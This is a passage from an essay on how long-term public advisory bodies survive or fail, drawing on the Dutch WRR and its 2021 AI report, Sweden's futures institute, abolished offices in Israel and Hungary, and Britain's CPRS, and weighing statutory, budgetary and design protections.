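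The founding act, *Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1976), tasks the council with informing the government about developments that could affect society in the long term. Members serve five-year terms, up to a maximum of two. Public bodies must supply the information the council needs. The council publishes its reports after the cabinet has seen them, except for anything that must stay secret. A 1997 amendment, *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1998), lets the council set its own work programme after consulting the prime minister, who has no veto.

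In other ways the council is close to the government. The prime minister nominates its members, its office is part of the prime minister's ministry, and all its money comes from the state. The ministry's 2026 budget has a single policy heading, worth €102.6 million (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, 2025). A prime minister could therefore probably shrink the council without asking parliament to vote specifically on it.

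No cabinet has abolished the WRR in more than fifty years. In 2022 about 40 people worked there, including researchers in 18 full-time posts, according to its *Zelfstudie t.b.v. Evaluatiecommissie Subramaniam* (2022). The council prepared this self-assessment for the outside review it commissions every five years.

*Ruimte voor bezinning* (Subramaniam, Denktaş and colleagues, 2023), a review based on conversations with 40 people, 16 of them from inside the council, praised the quality of the council's work and its distance from daily politics. It also found that the council's reports often had little immediate effect, because Dutch parties fix much of their policy in coalition agreements. One interviewee said that the council advises "for the next cabinet". A report on health care was an exception, directly influencing the coalition talks of 2021 because it came out just before them.

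The reviewers thought the biggest problem might be in the ministries, which had too few staff. Officials also changed jobs quickly and concentrated on the short term, so fewer people had time to use a long report. Protecting analysts by statute doesn't give ministries more officials to read their work.

### The Dutch report on AI

The Dutch cabinet asked the council for advice on AI in June 2018, and the council published its report, *Mission AI* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021), in November 2021. *Mission AI* called AI a "system technology", like the steam engine or electricity, whose effects on society nobody could fully map in advance. It gave the government five tasks: correct unrealistic ideas about AI, create the conditions for it to work well, involve the groups it affects, regulate it, and decide on the country's international position. The report also called for a standing meeting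 of ministers on AI and a coordination centre, as the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported.

The report was a good test of the government's duty to reply. The WRR writes on its web page *Independent position* that its founding act requires a response within three months. But neither the original act nor the amended text in the council's self-assessment sets a deadline. The prime minister only has to inform the council of the cabinet's findings. The three-month rule is in a general law on advisory councils, the Eerste Kamer's *Kaderwet adviescolleges*, and the council has been exempt from that law since 1997.

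In December 2021 the economics minister, Blok, sent the report to parliament and left the reply to the next cabinet, citing the report's length and complexity (Blok, 2021, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*). The Dutch government's reply, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2022), is dated 7 October 2022, nearly 11 months after the report was published and less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

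In their reply to the council, Dutch ministers agreed to make public bodies register the algorithms they use, and pointed to €2 million a year for teaching people digital skills. Much of the rest of the reply described work already under way. The council had also wanted a broad legislative agenda that dealt with AI's wider effects, such as lost jobs and energy use, but the government answered that it was not useful to make broad choices about regulation in advance.

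A register helps people find out how the state uses algorithms now, but the legislative agenda was the most forward-looking part of the advice. Still, because ministers had to reply, Dutch citizens can read which recommendation the ministers rejected and why, which nobody can do with advice that a British minister receives in private.

### Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies

Sweden's institute began in 1973 as a secretariat in the prime minister's office, after a commission led by the Social Democratic minister Alva Myrdal argued that a small country should study its own future. By 1980 the secretariat had moved to a research council, and in 1987 it became an independent foundation. Governments of both the left and the right helped move it away from ministers.

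The state still pays the institute a core grant and appoints its board, while the institute's researchers compete for grants from other funders. They work mostly as academics, on subjects such as population, democracy and the ethics of climate policy. They have also studied the ethics of AI and whether machines could become superintelligent.

This arrangement suits questions that take years to answer, and a minister gains little by interfering with it. But the institute doesn't have Finland's regular exchange with the government or the Dutch council's right to a reply, so a Swedish minister can ignore a paper on superintelligence without having to explain why.

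### The offices that Israel and Hungary abolished

In 2001 the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, amended its own governing law to create a Commission for Future Generations. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills that affected future generations. He could also delay legislation by asking for time to prepare his opinion. Some members complained about the cost and his interference in their work. His term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and in 2010 it repealed the law.

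Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the next year. He investigated complaints, commented on draft laws and could call for a halt to activities that damaged the environment. In 2010 the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution. From January 2012 a single ombudsman replaced Hungary's separate ombudsmen, with a deputy responsible for future generations. The deputy had much less power to act alone than Fülöp had.

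The experience of both offices matters for anyone designing an AI body with a right to intervene, though neither was set up to study AI. Both could obstruct a bill or building project that people wanted at the time, whereas the Finnish committee can only recommend. That difference may explain what happened to the three bodies better than their legal status does, although Hungary's new government was reorganising many independent institutions at the time and may not have singled out this office.

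### Six protections

Each common protection blocks some threats and leaves others.

| Protection | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Closure by a minister's memo | An empty post, a zero budget or repeal |
| Cross-party board | Control by one party | A majority that wants to cut spending |
| Multi-year money or an endowment | The annual budget round | Conditions on renewal, or a hostile new board |
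| Fixed share of a larger budget | Loss of money to more urgent work | Harmless questions, or cuts to the whole budget |
| Duty to publish or respond | Suppression of a finding | A late or empty reply |
| Several funders | One funder's withdrawal | Pressure to study what funders will pay for |

Israel's commission had a founding statute, but the post of commissioner stayed vacant for four years while the law was in force. A statute is still worth having, because repealing one takes a public vote and gives the office's allies time to organise, whereas Hegseth closed ONA by signing a memo.

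OTA had a statute and a cross-party board, but neither protected it from a majority that wanted a symbolic cut. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that at a hearing in April 1995, a Heritage Foundation representative said OTA did "good work and useful work", then argued for abolishing it. Finland's committee may be safer because its members are ordinary members of parliament, who benefit from it and remember it after they leave.

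An endowment gives more protection than a multi-year grant because it doesn't need renewing. In 1994 Sweden's centre-right government endowed several research foundations with money from funds that the Social Democrats had built up partly by taxing company profits. One of them, Mistra, received 2.5 billion kronor for environmental research. The foundations kept their capital when the Social Democrats returned to power, but the new government gained the right to appoint the boards that spent it.

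Endowments are also expensive at the start. If the money earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, an office costing £10 million a year would need:

£10 million ÷ 0.03 = £333 million

That is more than half of the British government's AI package of October 2026. Few chancellors would set aside that much for an office whose best work might embarrass them.

Setting aside a fixed share of an existing budget requires no extra money at the start. The genome project's 5 per cent rule protected funding for research on the project's social effects, but not the choice of questions. The amount also falls with the parent budget, so it would shrink under a cut like the one the White House proposed for the National Science Foundation.

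The Dutch AI report is the test of a duty to respond, which politicians don't always like having. The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, considered a bill that would have abolished the compulsory reply to advisory councils other than the WRR. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the Labour party acknowledged doubts about the three-month deadline but said they did not justify dropping the reply. Even a prompt reply can be evasive. The WRR has decided not to publish rejoinders to cabinet replies because doing so would draw it too far into politics, so members of parliament and journalists have to point out weak replies.

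Sweden's institute has several funders, so it could probably survive at a smaller size if it lost its state grant. Its researchers would then depend more on what other funders wanted to support. Having several funders also doesn't help much if they all follow the same fashion, as they might with AI.

### Influence and exposure

An office close to ministers can influence a decision before it is final, but it is also blamed when its advice is unwelcome. A more distant office is safer, but ministers can ignore it more easily.

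In 1971, Edward Heath's British government set up the Central Policy Review Staff in the Cabinet Office to advise all ministers collectively. In 1982 the staff wrote a paper on long-term public spending, with options that included replacing the National Health Service with private insurance. The paper leaked, which embarrassed the government, and Margaret Thatcher closed the unit after winning the 1983 election. The leak may not have been the only reason, but the paper would not have caused so much trouble if it had come from an office without access to the cabinet.

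Finland's committee has the opposite problem. Koskimaa and Raunio argue that if it took on the most divisive subjects, its members would start to split into government and opposition, as they do elsewhere in parliament. If it avoids them, it may become irrelevant. Tiihonen (2011), the committee's former general secretary, advised in *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* against routinely taking on legal matters, because the committee would lose its character as a parliamentary think tank. That character made the committee unusual, but it also kept the committee away from most decisions.

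The Dutch council is in between, and people disagree about which way it should move. Some people who spoke to Subramaniam and colleagues wanted recommendations that ministries could carry out immediately. Others feared that this would let political interests use the council for their own ends. The reviewers told it to stay with long-term strategy. The council's delayed influence is acceptable for a subject like population ageing, which changes little during one cabinet's term, but by the next cabinet's term AI may be a different technology from the one in the report.

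The trade-off has exceptions. Israel's commissioner worked for parliament, at some distance from ministers, but was still exposed because he could delay bills. Britain's OBR is close enough to the Treasury for its forecasts to shape every Budget, but an act of Parliament protects its judgement. Governments also need its forecasts every year, whereas a minister can usually serve a full term without a long-term study.

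### Pairing an inside unit with an outside body

A government can try to get both influence and independence by pairing a unit inside a ministry with a research body outside it. Civil servants in the unit can see unpublished plans and answer a minister within days. The outside researchers can take longer, publish what they find, and keep working if the minister closes the unit.

Britain has come close to this on AI and jobs. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, paid £1.8 million for a three-year review led by the economist Christopher Pissarides. In January 2025 the review recommended a unit on the future of work at the centre of government. A year later the government set up its AI and Future of Work Unit, with a panel of independent experts that included the review's former programme director. This account comes from *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) by IFOW, a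 research institute that hosted the review and has an interest in claiming credit for the unit. The unit is now part of AIEI, but IFOW can still comment on AIEI's work as long as it finds donors.

Graves and Schuman recommend a similar division of work for the US Congress. GAO's technology team would do most of the assessments, mainly on federal programmes and spending, and a small new office would scan for emerging technologies without going through GAO's bureaucracy. Opponents might call the new office a duplicate, as they did with OTA.

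Both halves of such a pair need people who understand AI. Finland's €70,000 would pay for about one researcher. The Dutch council's part-time members are professors who keep their university posts and usually work for the council two days a week, so the council gets senior people without paying full salaries. This would be harder to do with AI specialists, because many of the best informed work for AI companies, and an adviser employed by one would have a conflict of interest. AISI and AIEI recruit outside specialists as full-time staff, which costs more but avoids that conflict.

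They also need data. The Dutch act obliges public bodies to give the council information, but the council can only ask everyone else for it. That was reasonable in 1976, because the state held most of the statistics a long-range study would use, but the most useful records on AI belong to companies. A legislature could extend the duty to large AI developers and require analysts to keep trade secrets confidential. Without such a duty, an outside body would probably see even less than AIEI does, because it has less to offer the companies in return.

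A council that writes long reports also needs to publish shorter ones between them. Interviewees told the Dutch reviewers that the council could no longer spend three years on fast-moving subjects. It showed that it could work faster during the pandemic, when it and the Dutch academy of sciences wrote long-term scenarios and then worked back from them to the choices ministers faced at the time. Some interviewees suggested that it spend 20 to 30 per cent of its effort on shorter work, or about four or five of its 18 research posts. They also wanted it to update old reports when their subjects returned to the news. The 2021 AI report was an obvious candidate once ChatGPT came out.

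Quick work takes time from other research even when it goes well. As the council became more useful to parliament and the cabinet, it received more requests and had less time for subjects nobody had asked about. Pairing can help if the inside unit takes most of the urgent questions.

### Why the survivors can mislead

The long-term bodies in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden are easy to study because they still exist. They are small, cheap and polite, but many bodies that closed may have been too, so the survivors alone can't show that a long-term body should have these traits. ONA, for example, was also small, with about a dozen staff.

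A fairer method is to follow all the bodies in a group founded at about the same time. Several governments had similar hopes for planning and expert advice in the early 1970s, so the bodies they founded then form one such group.

| Body | Founded | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Policy Review Staff, Britain | 1971 | Cabinet Office | Closed in 1983 |
| WRR, Netherlands | 1972 | Prime minister's ministry, with its own act from 1976 | Still open |
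| OTA, United States | 1972 | Congress | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Secretariat for Future Studies, Sweden | 1973 | Prime minister's office at first | Still open as an independent foundation |
| ONA, United States | 1973 | Pentagon | Closed and reopened in 2025 |

Two of the five bodies no longer exist, and a third was closed for seven months. The two that never closed are both in countries where parties usually have to share power or bargain for support, which may make a new government less eager to abolish a body its predecessor created. But Israel also has coalition governments, and it abolished its commission. Five bodies are too few to separate the effect of a country's politics from that of an office's design, and the list omits any that historians have forgotten.

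A proper comparison would need a full list of such bodies across many countries, including those that closed within a year or two. Researchers would record each body's powers, budget and legal basis at the start, before looking at what happened to it, and follow them all for the same length of time. They would count an office that lost its staff or stopped covering difficult subjects as a partial failure, even if it still existed. Because an office can last for decades by never telling a government anything unwelcome, they would also need to know what each body found and whether anyone used it.
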